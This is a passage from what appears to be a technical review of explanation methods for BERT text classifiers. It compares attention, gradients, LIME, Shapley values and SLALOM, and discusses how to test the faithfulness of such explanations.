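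$$\nabla_{x_j} f = \alpha_j\left[W_v^{T}W^{T} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,W(v_j - \bar v)\,W_k^{T}q\right]$$

Here *q* is the [CLS] query, $W_v$ and $W_k$ produce the values and keys, *W* is the output layer, and $\bar v$ is the attention-weighted average of the value vectors. The first term describes how changing the word alters the information it sends to [CLS]. The second describes how the change alters the attention the word receives, which matters only if its value vector differs from the average.

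Multiplying by the input vector makes the result easier to compare with the other two explanations:

| Method | Score of word *j* |
|---|---|
| Attention | $\alpha_j$ |
| Gradient times input | $\alpha_j W v_j + \alpha_j \dfrac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,W(v_j - \bar v)$ |
| LIME | $\frac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_j W v_j - \tilde\alpha_j W \tilde v_j\right)$, approximately |

Gradient times input and LIME both include the term $\alpha_j W v_j$, which is the word's contribution to the output. Unlike an attention weight, this term can be negative. Gradient times input adds the effect of a small change in attention, while LIME subtracts what [UNK] would have contributed in the word's place.

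In one film review, only attention ranked "popular" as the most important word. All the methods gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient times input showed that it counted against a positive label.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and perturbations provide more useful insights than attention alone. Their formulas support this convincingly for the model they studied. The formulas don't show whether gradients or perturbations are better, because the two methods measure different things about the model. They also don't extend directly to BERT, which has more than one layer.

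### Putting attention into Shapley values

Attention weights become more informative when combined with gradients. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, use such a combination to calculate Shapley values for fine-tuned BERT classifiers without running them on altered texts. They start with a matrix for the predicted class:

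$$M = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{\ell h} \circ \mathrm{ReLU}(G^{\ell h})$$

$A^{\ell h}$ contains the attention weights of head *h* in layer $\ell$, and $G^{\ell h}$ contains the gradients of the class score with respect to those weights. The circle means entry-by-entry multiplication. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so *M* contains only attention that supports the predicted class.

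They then define the payoff for a set of words *S*. The simplest version adds up the entries for attention from [CLS]:

$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} M_{\mathrm{CLS},i}$$

Each word adds the same amount to every set, so its Shapley value is $M_{\mathrm{CLS},i}$. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that the Shapley calculation changes nothing here. Two other versions use the attention between pairs of words. One adds the entries for both directions, and the other takes the larger of the two, which makes the payoff non-linear.

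The approach is fast because it needs only one forward and one backward pass. In removal tests, the [CLS] version performed about as well as SHAP, within uncertainty, while attention without gradients did much worse. This suggests that gradients supply much of the information missing from attention.

However, these Shapley values divide up a payoff computed from attention and gradients, not the classifier's output for partial texts. Their mathematical guarantees apply only to that substitute. Eggen and colleagues say the scores describe the model only as far as the substitute does. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proof that attention flows are Shapley values has the same limit, because its payoff is the flow through the attention weights.

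The substitute also can't show that "slow" counts against a positive label, because ReLU removes negative gradients. It treats a position in a late layer as if it still represented the original word. In a preliminary look at selected sentences, Eggen and colleagues found only weak and inconsistent correlations between raw attention weights and word-pair interactions in the classifier's output.

### What perturbation avoids and what it leaves unexplained

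Perturbation methods change the input words before BERT mixes their information and then measure the change in the output, so they don't have to assume that a vector inside the model represents one word. If the vector for "good" has absorbed information from "not" by the third layer, removing "not" from the input removes that information too, and the change in the output includes the effect. It also includes the word's influence on attention weights and its effects in the feed-forward networks.

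Perturbation scores don't show how a word's influence reaches the output, though. Two transformers could both give the earlier "not good" probabilities for all four versions of the text but combine the words differently. In the first, "good" attends to "not" in an early layer, its vector comes to represent something unfavourable, and [CLS] attends to that vector. In the second, [CLS] takes in information from the two words separately, and a later feed-forward network combines it. For a given removal method, the two models have identical leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley scores, because these depend only on the four outputs.

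The route can matter to someone who wants to repair a model or predict how it will handle other texts. Both models handle "not good" in the same way, but one might fail on "not only good". To tell them apart, a researcher could block the attention from "good" to "not" in the early layers and change nothing else. If the probability of "positive" rose sharply, the model probably relied on that route. A known weakness of this test is that the model was never trained with attention blocked in this way.

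The disadvantage is small if the aim is to find which words a prediction depends on. A developer checking whether a classifier uses a director's name doesn't need to know which attention heads carry the information. Finding out how the classifier combines the name with the rest of the review requires a different kind of evidence.

### Neurons and learned features

One way to study the route is to find out what the individual numbers inside BERT, called neurons, represent. Researchers often collect the texts that give a neuron its highest values and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this method can produce convincing but contradictory answers.

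Researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the same BERT-base model, without fine-tuning it, and recorded the final [CLS] vectors. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 had its highest values for sentences asking about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering dataset, its top sentences described historical events and began with dates. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described people handling objects, such as pulling out a document or taking a business card from a pocket.

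Two people then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences had high values or came from a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for individual neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of all 768 neurons. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

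Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. BERT places sentences from different datasets in different regions of its vector space, so the top sentences for a neuron come from unrelated regions. Sentences within each region tend to have similar meanings, which creates a pattern even if the neuron doesn't represent it. People are also quick to see patterns, though some people do this much more than others.

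A few directions did work consistently. For 1.9% of pairs of a neuron and a common token, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's value in all four datasets, compared with 23% to 30% within a single dataset. Many patterns that look meaningful in one dataset therefore fail to hold in another. An explanation of a restaurant review that refers to "the song-title neuron" could be wrong even if that neuron did affect the prediction.

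Researchers now often use sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. These networks rewrite a model's vector as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether SHAP could find the important ones among 32,768 features from the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small, a generative model. They trained small classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the features, then explained the classifiers with SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient times input.

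To measure what the features did in GPT-2 itself, the researchers strengthened or switched off one feature at a time and recorded how much GPT-2 then favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. For a small neural classifier with 116 features, the three explanation methods agreed moderately to strongly, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But SHAP's correlation with the size of the features' effects was only 0.28, and its correlation with their direction was not statistically significant (−0.16).

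Agreement between explanation methods is therefore weak evidence that they are right. However, the low correlations may not be entirely due to errors in SHAP. SHAP explained the small classifiers, while the interventions measured GPT-2's next-word scores. A classifier can rely on features that GPT-2 barely uses, in which case a perfect explanation of the classifier would still fail this test. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose the mismatch deliberately, to test whether the explanation scores reflected anything about the language model.

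They also edited sentences so they knew where the change in sentiment came from. They measured how often a changed feature ranked above an unchanged one, where 50% is chance. When they added a clause expressing an opinion, SHAP scored 79%. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, it scored 52%, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of those cases. They suggest that deleting a word changes many features slightly, so no single feature stands out.

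## Whether one score per word can describe a transformer

A list of word scores suggests that the classifier's output is a constant plus the scores of all the words in the text. LIME fits such an additive model explicitly. People often read SHAP scores the same way, and expect the output to fall by 0.3 when they remove a word that scored 0.3. Leemann and colleagues proved that a slightly simplified transformer cannot match any additive model exactly, apart from trivial cases. The proof is correct, but it rules out less than it seems to, because a local explanation only has to describe altered versions of one text.

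### Repeating a word

The theorem concerns rules of the form

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(t_i)$$

where *F* is the log odds, *b* is a constant and $w_i(t_i)$ is the weight of token $t_i$ in position *i*. A word can have different weights in different positions, but its weight can't depend on the other words. Leemann and colleagues prove that no transformer without position vectors satisfies this formula for all texts up to some maximum length of at least two tokens. The only exceptions are models whose output is constant or depends on the first token alone.

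The proof uses texts that repeat one word, such as "perfect", "perfect perfect" and so on. Without position vectors, every copy has the same key and the same value vector *v*. In a text of *k* copies, the softmax gives each copy a weight of 1/*k*, so the attention output is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{k}\, v = v$$

The result is the same for one copy of the word as for twenty. But an additive model adds the word's weight again with each new copy, so it can match the transformer only if that weight is zero. The same argument applies to every later layer, because the first layer outputs identical vectors that don't depend on the number of copies, *k*.

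*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) points out that a transformer with no position information that attends in both directions represents only the proportions of the tokens, so "10" and "1100" get the same representation. Pasting a review in twice would not change such a model's output, while an additive model would count all the evidence twice.

### Ten words with known weights

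Leemann and colleagues also tested ordinary models, which do have position vectors, using a dataset they generated from ten words. "Perfect" had a weight of 1.5, "best" 1.0, "good" 0.6, "ok" −0.6, "bad" −1.0 and "worst" −1.5, while "the", "we", "movie" and "watch" had zero. They drew random texts averaging 15 words, added up the weights in each text to get the log odds, and drew its label with the corresponding probability. The correct rule was therefore additive, with known weights.

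They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on this data, then gave them texts that repeated "perfect". The log odds should have risen by 1.5 with every copy. Simple feed-forward networks roughly followed this line, but the transformers' outputs hardly changed, however many layers they had. A four-layer BERT model gave these results:

| Text | BERT's log odds |
|---|---|
| "perfect" | 2.5 |
| "perfect perfect" | 2.5 |
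| "worst" | −2.6 |
| "worst worst" | −2.5 |
| "worst perfect" | 0.0 |

In the first two rows, "perfect" adds nothing in second position. An additive model would therefore have to give "worst perfect" the same log odds as "worst", −2.6, but BERT's output was 0.0.

The repeated texts were very unusual, though. Only one word in twenty was "perfect", so a random ten-word text would contain nothing else about once in ten trillion times. A linear model with one weight per word described BERT better on 10,000 ordinary texts from the same dataset. Its mean squared error was 0.26 for a one-layer BERT and 0.45 for a twelve-layer one, so it was typically off by 0.5 to 0.7. The true log odds in this dataset have a standard deviation of about 2.4, so one weight per word was inaccurate but still useful.

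Leemann and colleagues also fitted an additive model with a separate weight for every word in every position. Its errors were larger, at 0.43 and 0.51, even though it includes the simpler model as a special case. The larger errors must come from how they fitted its 300 weights, so they aren't evidence against additive models.

### What [CLS] changes

The proof treats [CLS] as an ordinary token, but a real BERT input has exactly one [CLS], however long the text is. "[CLS] perfect" and "[CLS] perfect perfect" therefore don't consist of one repeated token. As the text gets longer, the share of attention on [CLS] can fall, so the model's output can depend on the number of words.

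In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) studied one-layer transformers that report how often each token occurs in the input. Without a special token at the start, softmax attention hid the counts, and the models did well only with a large feed-forward layer. With the special token, a single neuron in that layer was enough, provided the vectors had at least as many dimensions as there were different tokens. In one trained model they examined, attention to the special token stood in for the count.

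A similar trick makes a transformer almost additive. Suppose [CLS] gives itself 1,000 times as much attention as it gives any word, its own value is zero, and each word's value is 1,000 times its weight *w*. For a text of *n* words, the output is

$$\frac{1000}{1000 + n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(t_i)$$

One "perfect" gives 1.499 instead of 1.5, and ten give 14.85 instead of 15. For any text of up to 30 words, the output is within 3% of the additive rule, and replacing 1,000 with a larger number would bring it closer.

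*Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of solution for a single attention layer that counts the spaces in a text. It proves that softmax attention with a linear output can't count exactly, but can come arbitrarily close up to any fixed length if its parameters are large enough. To get the right count after rounding, the longest vector in the model must grow in proportion to the maximum length *L*, or to $L^{3/4}$ if the model normalises the attention output with learned parameters.

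Leemann and colleagues argue that position vectors make no practical difference. In their view, a model could use them to work out the length of a text, but its feed-forward network would then have to undo the softmax for every possible input, and the number of inputs grows exponentially with length. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) partly supports this, since the feed-forward network in its solution has to invert the function 1/*x* to recover a count, and the network's width must grow with the length of the text. But that growth is linear, and the solution with [CLS] needs no inversion. Leemann and colleagues treat every text as a separate case to memorise, which seems too pessimistic.

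None of this shows that training finds an almost additive solution. In the ten-word experiment, it evidently didn't find one that worked for repeated words. The theorem alone can't explain that failure, because the models had both [CLS] and position vectors.

### Texts of a fixed length

The proof compares texts of different lengths. A perturbation method that fills every gap with [MASK] never does this, because all the altered versions have as many tokens as the original. Suppose [CLS] pays equal attention to all *d* positions, whatever they contain, and ignores itself. Let $v_j$ be the value of word *j*, $v_M$ the value of [MASK], and $z_j$ equal to 1 if word *j* is present and 0 if not. The output is then

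$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big[z_j v_j + (1 - z_j)v_M\big] = v_M + \sum_{j=1}^{d} z_j\,\frac{v_j - v_M}{d}$$

This model is exactly additive. Each word has a fixed score of $(v_j - v_M)/d$, so LIME or SHAP would describe the model perfectly. Leemann and colleagues prove elsewhere in their paper that a transformer can represent weighted averages of this kind.

The same model is not additive when words are deleted. Suppose three words have values of 3, 0 and 0, so the model's output, their average, is 1. Deleting either zero-valued word raises the output by 0.5, to 1.5, but deleting both raises it by 2, to 3. If [MASK] also has a value of zero, masking either or both of these words leaves the output at 1. The removal method can therefore determine whether one score per word is enough.

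A trained BERT model doesn't spread its attention equally, and it mixes words over many layers, so the example doesn't describe how BERT works. But it shows that the theorem doesn't settle whether word scores can describe BERT's response to masking.

### Approximate and exact descriptions

LIME's rule only has to be approximately right for altered versions of a single review, rather than exact for every text. Lopardo and colleagues' formula for LIME scores, described earlier, matched LIME's output well for a one-layer transformer with [CLS] and position vectors. However, their assumptions make an additive approximation easier. They assume that the text fills only a small part of a fixed window and that the padding after it also receives attention. Replacing one word then hardly changes the total by which the softmax divides, so each word's contribution stays nearly constant. BERT classifiers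 normally block attention to padding, so they lack this advantage. Lopardo and colleagues also note that the formula can fail when many tokens are identical, as in the repeated-word proof.

Additive approximations can also work well for much larger transformers. *ContextCite* (2024) uses a linear model to attribute a generative model's output to parts of its context. Unlike LIME, it doesn't concentrate on altered inputs close to the original, yet the paper reports that the linear model is often faithful. This is indirect evidence about BERT, but it shows that a transformer can be close to additive over the inputs an explanation has to cover.

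Shapley values don't require the classifier to be additive. Sarpong and Commey place no restriction on the model's structure, and note that most additive methods aim to divide the difference between the prediction and a reference output. The scores only need to add up to that difference. The theorem undermines the further assumption that the same scores predict the output for every partial text.

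A second experiment by Leemann and colleagues illustrates the difference. They computed SHAP scores for texts that repeated "perfect" and compared them with the word's true weight of 1.5. For BERT and GPT-2, the scores were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. Accurate Shapley values would follow this pattern if the model's output stayed the same however often the word appeared. If the output is always 2.5 above that for an empty text, a single copy gets 2.5, while five interchangeable copies get 0.5 each. The scores misrepresent the rule behind the data because the model had not learned that rule. That matters to a scientist who uses explanations to learn about the data, but the scores can still be an accurate description of the model.

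### SLALOM gives each word two numbers

Leemann and colleagues propose an alternative to additive explanations, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, or SLALOM. It gives every token a value *v* and an importance *s*, both single numbers. The value is the log odds the token would produce alone, and the importance determines how much the token counts when there are others:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

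The output is a weighted average of the values, like the output of an attention head. Adding the same number to all the importances doesn't change the output, so the method fixes their sum, for example at zero.

Suppose "good" has a value of 2 and an importance of 1, while "the" has a value of 0.5 and an importance of −1. In "the good", the weight of "good" is $e^1/(e^1 + e^{-1}) = 0.88$ and the weight of "the" is 0.12. The log odds are 0.88 × 2 + 0.12 × 0.5, or about 1.82. An additive model with the same values would predict 2.5. "The" lowers the log odds from 2 to 1.82 even though its value is positive, because that value is below the average so far. In general, if a new word receives a weight of $\alpha$, it changes the output by

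$$\alpha\,(v - F_{\text{before}})$$

The same word can therefore raise the log odds of one text and lower those of another, which no fixed score can express.

SLALOM also handles redundant words better. If "wonderful" and "delicious" both have a value of 2, a text containing only one or both of them has log odds of 2. When there are neutral words around them, the second positive word raises the log odds, but by less than the first. For example, with ten neutral words of value 0 and importance −1, one positive word of value 2 and importance 1 gives log odds of 0.85, while two give 1.19.

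If a model follows SLALOM exactly, the two numbers are easy to measure. Running the model on each word alone gives the values, and pairing each word with a reference word gives the importances. This takes 2*m* − 1 runs for *m* different words. In the example, the output of 1.82 for "the good" lies 88% of the way from 0.5 to 2, so "good" has a weight of 0.88, and its importance must exceed that of "the" by $\log(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$.

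This calculation is numerically unstable, so Leemann and colleagues fit the numbers to many altered texts instead. A fast version uses random pairs of words from the text. With 5,000 runs, it took 2.0 seconds per explanation, compared with 3.9 for LIME and 11.6 for SHAP, because two-word texts are quick to process. But these texts are very unlike the reviews the classifier was trained on. A second version deletes up to five random tokens from the original and took 3.8 seconds.

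SLALOM's main weakness is that it combines word values by weighted average, and an average can't lie outside the range of those values. The earlier "not good" classifier gives log odds of −0.8 for "not", 2.2 for "good" and −2.2 for both together, and no weighted average of the first two numbers equals −2.2. A lower value for "not" would fix the prediction for the phrase but make the prediction for "not" alone wrong. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases and clauses.

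### How well SLALOM predicts and ranks

On the ten-word dataset, SLALOM described the BERT models better than a linear model did, although the correct rule was linear. Its mean squared error was 0.07, compared with 0.26 for the linear model, when BERT had one layer, and 0.19 compared with 0.45 when it had twelve. The advantage was small for a one-layer GPT-2, at 0.17 compared with 0.20.

Leemann and colleagues then took real reviews, deleted up to ten random tokens from each, and used each method's explanation to predict the change in the model's output. The slower version of SLALOM had up to 70% less mean squared error than the next-best method, relevance propagation, so its typical error was up to about 45% smaller.

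Part of this advantage may come from the altered texts SLALOM learned from rather than from its formula. Those texts were reviews with up to five random tokens removed, and they closely resemble the test texts. By default, LIME learns from texts with half their words removed on average. Fitting a linear model to SLALOM's altered texts would separate the two effects.

SLALOM had little advantage in ranking the words. To obtain a single ranking, Leemann and colleagues multiplied each value by $e^s$. The insertion test adds the top-scored tokens first and checks how quickly the prediction recovers, so lower scores are better. The deletion test removes them first, and higher scores are better. These are the results for BERT:

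| Reviews and test | SLALOM, slower version | SLALOM, fast version | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, insertion | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| Films, deletion | 0.901 | 0.885 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Restaurants, insertion | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Restaurants, deletion | 0.667 | 0.863 | 0.797 | 0.859 |

On film reviews, the slower version of SLALOM beat LIME and SHAP only by margins close to the statistical uncertainty. On restaurant reviews, it did much worse than either in the deletion test, possibly because it had learned from texts with at most five tokens removed, while the test removes many more. LIME and SHAP can therefore find the influential words about as well as SLALOM, even if their scores predict the size of a change less accurately. The models were smaller than BERT-base, with two layers for film reviews and six for restaurant reviews.

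The ranking formula $v e^s$ is also flawed. Leemann and colleagues present it as proportional to the effect of slightly reducing a word's presence, but their derivation gives that effect as $\alpha(v - F)$, where *F* is the output for the full text. The two are proportional only if *F* is zero. In "the good", $v e^s$ gives "the" a positive score, although removing the word would raise the log odds. Combining $v$ and $s$ in this way loses the dependence on context that SLALOM was meant to capture.

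Keeping the two numbers separate can help find weaknesses. Leemann and colleagues examined the tokens with an importance above 2 in 15 film reviews. Some words that aren't clearly negative, including "somehow", "probably" and "however", had strongly negative values. Four small edits, such as adding some of these words, changed a review's label from positive to negative while leaving its content essentially the same. This is a single example, and ordinary word scores might have led them to the same words.

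### Scores for pairs of words and phrases

In SLALOM, every word affects the weight of every other word, but only because they share a denominator. It has no way to represent a special relationship between two particular words, such as "not" and "good". A score for the pair can do this. The simplest version applies the earlier calculation for "not good" to any two words in a text:

$$I_{ij} = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) - v(N \setminus \{j\}) + v(N \setminus \{i, j\})$$

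Again, $v(S)$ is the classifier's output when only the words in $S$ remain. Suppose a review containing "wonderful" and "delicious" has a 0.95 probability of being positive. Removing only one of these words lowers the probability to 0.93, and removing both lowers it to 0.40. Each word has a leave-one-out score of only 0.02, but their interaction is 0.95 − 0.93 − 0.93 + 0.40 = −0.51. The interaction is negative because the words are largely redundant.

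Calculating this for every pair in a 100-word text takes 5,051 runs, about as many as a default LIME explanation. Pair scores still leave out larger groups of words, which SPEX can find when only a few groups matter. A list of 4,950 pair scores is also much harder to read than 100 word scores.

Pairs especially suit inputs with two parts, such as a claim and its evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives the example of a claim that mentions the most populous county in the USA and evidence that mentions Los Angeles County. A list of single words could highlight "county" and "USA" without showing that the two phrases refer to the same place. The thesis argues for pairing whole phrases because pairs of single words can also be hard to interpret.

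The thesis reprints *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024), which compares all three kinds of explanation. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and BART, which has both an encoder and a decoder, on SNLI and FEVER. They used Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients to score single words, word pairs and phrase pairs, which made 12 combinations of dataset, model and technique.

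The researchers formed phrases by treating tokens as points in a network, with the pair scores as the strengths of the links between them. An algorithm grouped tokens with strong links to each other, and neighbouring tokens in a group became a phrase. The score of a phrase pair was the average of the word-pair scores inside it. Because a phrase contains more words than a single-word explanation, the researchers masked or kept the same number of tokens for each kind of explanation.

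Single words were the most comprehensive in 7 of the 12 cases and word pairs in the other 5. Phrase pairs were the most sufficient in 7 cases, compared with 3 for single words. Sun and colleagues explain that phrases include surrounding words that contribute little to the prediction, so masking them has less effect, but keeping them makes the remaining text more coherent. Part of the gain in sufficiency may therefore come from giving the classifier less unusual text. On FEVER, both kinds of pairs often failed to beat randomly chosen words on sufficiency.

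The researchers also trained a second model to predict the classifier's labels, with the explanations as extra input. Phrase pairs helped most in 9 of the 12 cases, raising the F1 score by up to 7.9 points compared with no explanation. So phrase pairs do contain information about the classifier's decisions, though a model may use that information differently from a person.

The results are weaker evidence about interactions than the names of the methods suggest. To score a pair with Shapley values, Sun and colleagues take each word's average contribution but count only the orders in which the other word comes first, then average the two results. In an additive model where two words have weights of 2 and 1, the pair would score 0.75 even though the words don't interact. The attention-based pairs use weights from the last layer, where each position already contains information about many words.

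Agreement with human annotators was also uneven. For BERT on SNLI, phrase pairs based on attention reached 57.4%, compared with 33.8% for random pairs, but those based on Shapley values reached only 30.2%. Such agreement measures only plausibility, and the faithfulness tests can't show whether the pairs were right either, because they masked all the words from the selected pairs together. This tests whether the words mattered but not whether the explanation had paired them correctly. A better test would use the scores to predict the classifier's output without the first word of a pair, without the second and without both, then compare these predictions with the actual outputs.

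## How faithful the explanations prove

Because no one knows the true reasons for a BERT classifier's prediction, researchers test explanations indirectly. They plant a clue in the training data and see which methods find it, mask the words an explanation scores highest, compare methods, or reword the text and see whether the scores change. The results often conflict, and much of the conflict comes from the tests themselves.

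### Planting a shortcut

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) added artificial tokens that determined the label to the training texts of BERT and LSTM classifiers. A model trained on such texts can predict the label correctly by relying on the planted token. If it does, a faithful explanation should rank that token highest.

The simplest shortcut the researchers planted was a single token. In harder versions, a token counted only when a second one was present, or the label depended on the order of two tokens. An explanation's score is the share of its top tokens that were planted, so if two were planted and a method's top two include one of them, it scores 0.5. A list of word scores can get full marks on the ordered pair without showing that the order mattered.

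Some of the most popular configurations did badly even on the simplest shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues advise repeating the test for each new combination of task and model, rather than recommending one method for everything.

Failing this test is strong evidence against a method, because the clue is about as easy to find as possible. Passing is weaker evidence in a method's favor, since real reviews rarely contain one token that determines the label, and a method that finds such a token may still miss ten words that each contribute a little. The test also works only if the model has learned the shortcut, and the earlier ten-word experiment showed that BERT doesn't always learn the rule behind its labels.

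### LIME, Shapley values and gradients on BERT

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues made a much broader comparison on ordinary data. They trained BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network on sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets, with five random seeds each. The film reviews averaged 835 tokens, over BERT's limit of 512.

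To measure faithfulness, they masked the top-scored 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and plotted the model's performance. A smaller area under the curve means that performance fell faster, so lower is better. These are some of the results for BERT:

| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
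| Shapley sampling | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |
| Leave-one-out, zero baseline | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Gradient times input, length | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Gradient times input, average | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |

LIME beat random scores on the two kinds of short text, while Shapley sampling and leave-one-out barely did. (Shapley sampling's result on sentence pairs is identical to the result for random scores, including the standard deviation, which may be a copying error.) On film reviews, all three did worse than random, although LIME's results varied so much between seeds that this could be chance. Gradients did no better than random on the reviews either. Shapley sampling took about 4,500 times as much computation as a gradient on these reviews.

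Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based explanations are best, but the last two rows of the table complicate this. Both rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they turn the 768 numbers for each token into one score. The first takes the length of the vector, and the second takes the average, which ranks the words exactly as the earlier signed gradient-times-input score does. A vector containing just 3 and −3 has a length of 4.2 and an average of zero. On sentence pairs, this choice made a 20-point difference, more than the gap between LIME and the better gradient score.

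The advantage of gradients may also depend on how the model responds to [MASK]. These classifiers had ordinary fine-tuning, but when Madsen and colleagues tested RoBERTa after masked fine-tuning, signed leave-one-out easily beat integrated gradients on film-review sentences.

Besides faithfulness, the study measured whether the scores revealed how confident the model was, whether they agreed with words that people had marked, and whether similar internal activations came with similar explanations. Shapley sampling and LIME did best at revealing confidence, which makes sense because they calculate their scores from changes in confidence. Averaged over all the properties, LIME had the highest score for BERT on sentence pairs, at 0.81, just ahead of gradient times input at 0.80. But LIME was 11 points worse in the masking test, so the average is the wrong measure for someone who wants to know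 what the model relied on.

### Why deletion scores can't rank models

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) argue in *Faithful to Whom?* that masking tests don't work for comparing models, even if they can compare explanation methods. One earlier study had used them this way, found that RoBERTa scored lower than BERT, and suggested that RoBERTa might be less interpretable.

They took BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for four tasks and scored the words with integrated gradients. Then they replaced the top-scored token with [UNK], then the next, until the predicted label changed. If text *k* has $n_k$ tokens and its label changes after $c_k$ replacements, the score over *K* texts is

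$$1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{c_k}{n_k}$$

A text whose label never changes counts as if every token had been necessary, so it contributes nothing to the score.

This happened often. For example, one classifier gave "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% probability of being positive. The explanation sensibly ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest, and replacing all three lowered the probability to 71.7%. But replacing "The" as well raised it to 86.0%, and leaving only "words" raised it to 94.8%. The explanation got the worst possible score because this classifier rates a nearly empty text as positive.

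| Task | Accuracy (F1), BERT / RoBERTa | Deletion score, BERT / RoBERTa | Label never changed, BERT / RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.910 / 0.920 | 0.491 / 0.455 | 35% / 36% |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 0.903 / 0.907 | 0.304 / 0.118 | 9% / 86% |
| Toxic comments, another dataset | 0.836 / 0.830 | 0.103 / 0.050 | 88% / 94% |
| Tweets about climate change | 0.650 / 0.746 | 0.678 / 0.722 | 6% / 14% |

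On the Wikipedia comments, the two models were about equally accurate, but BERT's deletion score was more than twice RoBERTa's. The last column shows that BERT changed its classification of nearly every comment as words were replaced with [UNK], while RoBERTa mostly kept its classifications. About 91% of the comments in this dataset are inoffensive, so BERT must have started classifying many harmless comments as toxic. Removing words from an inoffensive comment shouldn't make it toxic, so RoBERTa's low score reflects the more sensible behaviour.

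Excluding the texts whose label never changed gives a fairer comparison. BERT needed an average of about 67% of the tokens replaced before it switched labels, and RoBERTa only about 16%. By that measure, the explanations for RoBERTa identified the decisive words much sooner, which reverses the ranking. This isn't a good way to rank the models either, because it compares different sets of comments, but it shows how much the original ranking depends on one scoring rule.

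Crothers and colleagues trace the difference to how each model represents altered texts. When they replaced about half the tokens in the Wikipedia comments, BERT's average text vector moved much further from its original direction than RoBERTa's did. Retraining the same model can also change its score a great deal. When they fine-tuned BERT on the second set of toxic comments with adversarial examples included, its deletion score on ordinary comments rose from 0.103 to 0.321, 0.417, 0.476 or 0.805, depending on which of four kinds of attack the examples came from.

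They still consider these tests meaningful for comparing explanations of a single model. But Pham and colleagues had shown that, even in such comparisons, a test favours methods that remove words the same way it does.

### When methods disagree

*Order in the Court*, the 2021 comparison mentioned earlier, tested whether LIME, integrated gradients, three related methods and attention agree with each other on two neural architectures. In most cases, none of them agreed. Whether this kind of result shows that the explanations are unreliable depends on which methods disagree, though people often read it as proof.

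If KernelSHAP and permutation sampling give different scores with the same removal method, at least one is wrong, because both estimate the same Shapley values. But leave-one-out and Shapley values can disagree without either being wrong, as they did about "good" in the "not good" example. *Order in the Court* concludes that rank correlation with another method does not measure an explanation's quality.

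Rank correlations can also exaggerate a disagreement. Suppose two explanations of a 20-word review agree on the two most important words and order the other 18 at random. Their Spearman correlation would average only 0.27, even though someone who reads only the top two words would see no difference between them.

Disagreement is still a useful warning. If two methods rank different words highest for one prediction, a developer who has seen only one of the explanations shouldn't be confident about what the classifier relied on. The developer could delete each disputed word and run the classifier again.

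### Rewording the text

An explanation should also stay similar when the text changes in small ways that don't affect the classifier's reasoning. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) tested whether swapping a few words for near-synonyms could change LIME's explanations. Its program, XAIFooler, leaves the top-scored words alone and can change up to 10% of a text, or three words in short texts. It tries replacements of the same part of speech and keeps one only if the predicted label stays the same, the text's meaning stays close and the explanation becomes less like the original explanation.

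In one description of symptoms, changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" left the classifier's diagnosis of peptic ulcers unchanged, but moved the word "joint" (in "joint pain") from third place in the explanation to eleventh.

That is a striking example, but LIME's scores vary even when the text doesn't. Burger and colleagues measured this variation too, which makes the attack much easier to judge. The table shows how many of LIME's top words for BERT stayed at the top:

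| Texts | Top words compared | Unchanged text | Random synonyms | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, about 230 tokens | 5 | 83% | 80% | 72% |
| Descriptions of symptoms, about 29 | 3 | 85% | 80% | 74% |
| Sentences for a gender-bias task, about 11 | 2 | 87% | 75% | 71% |

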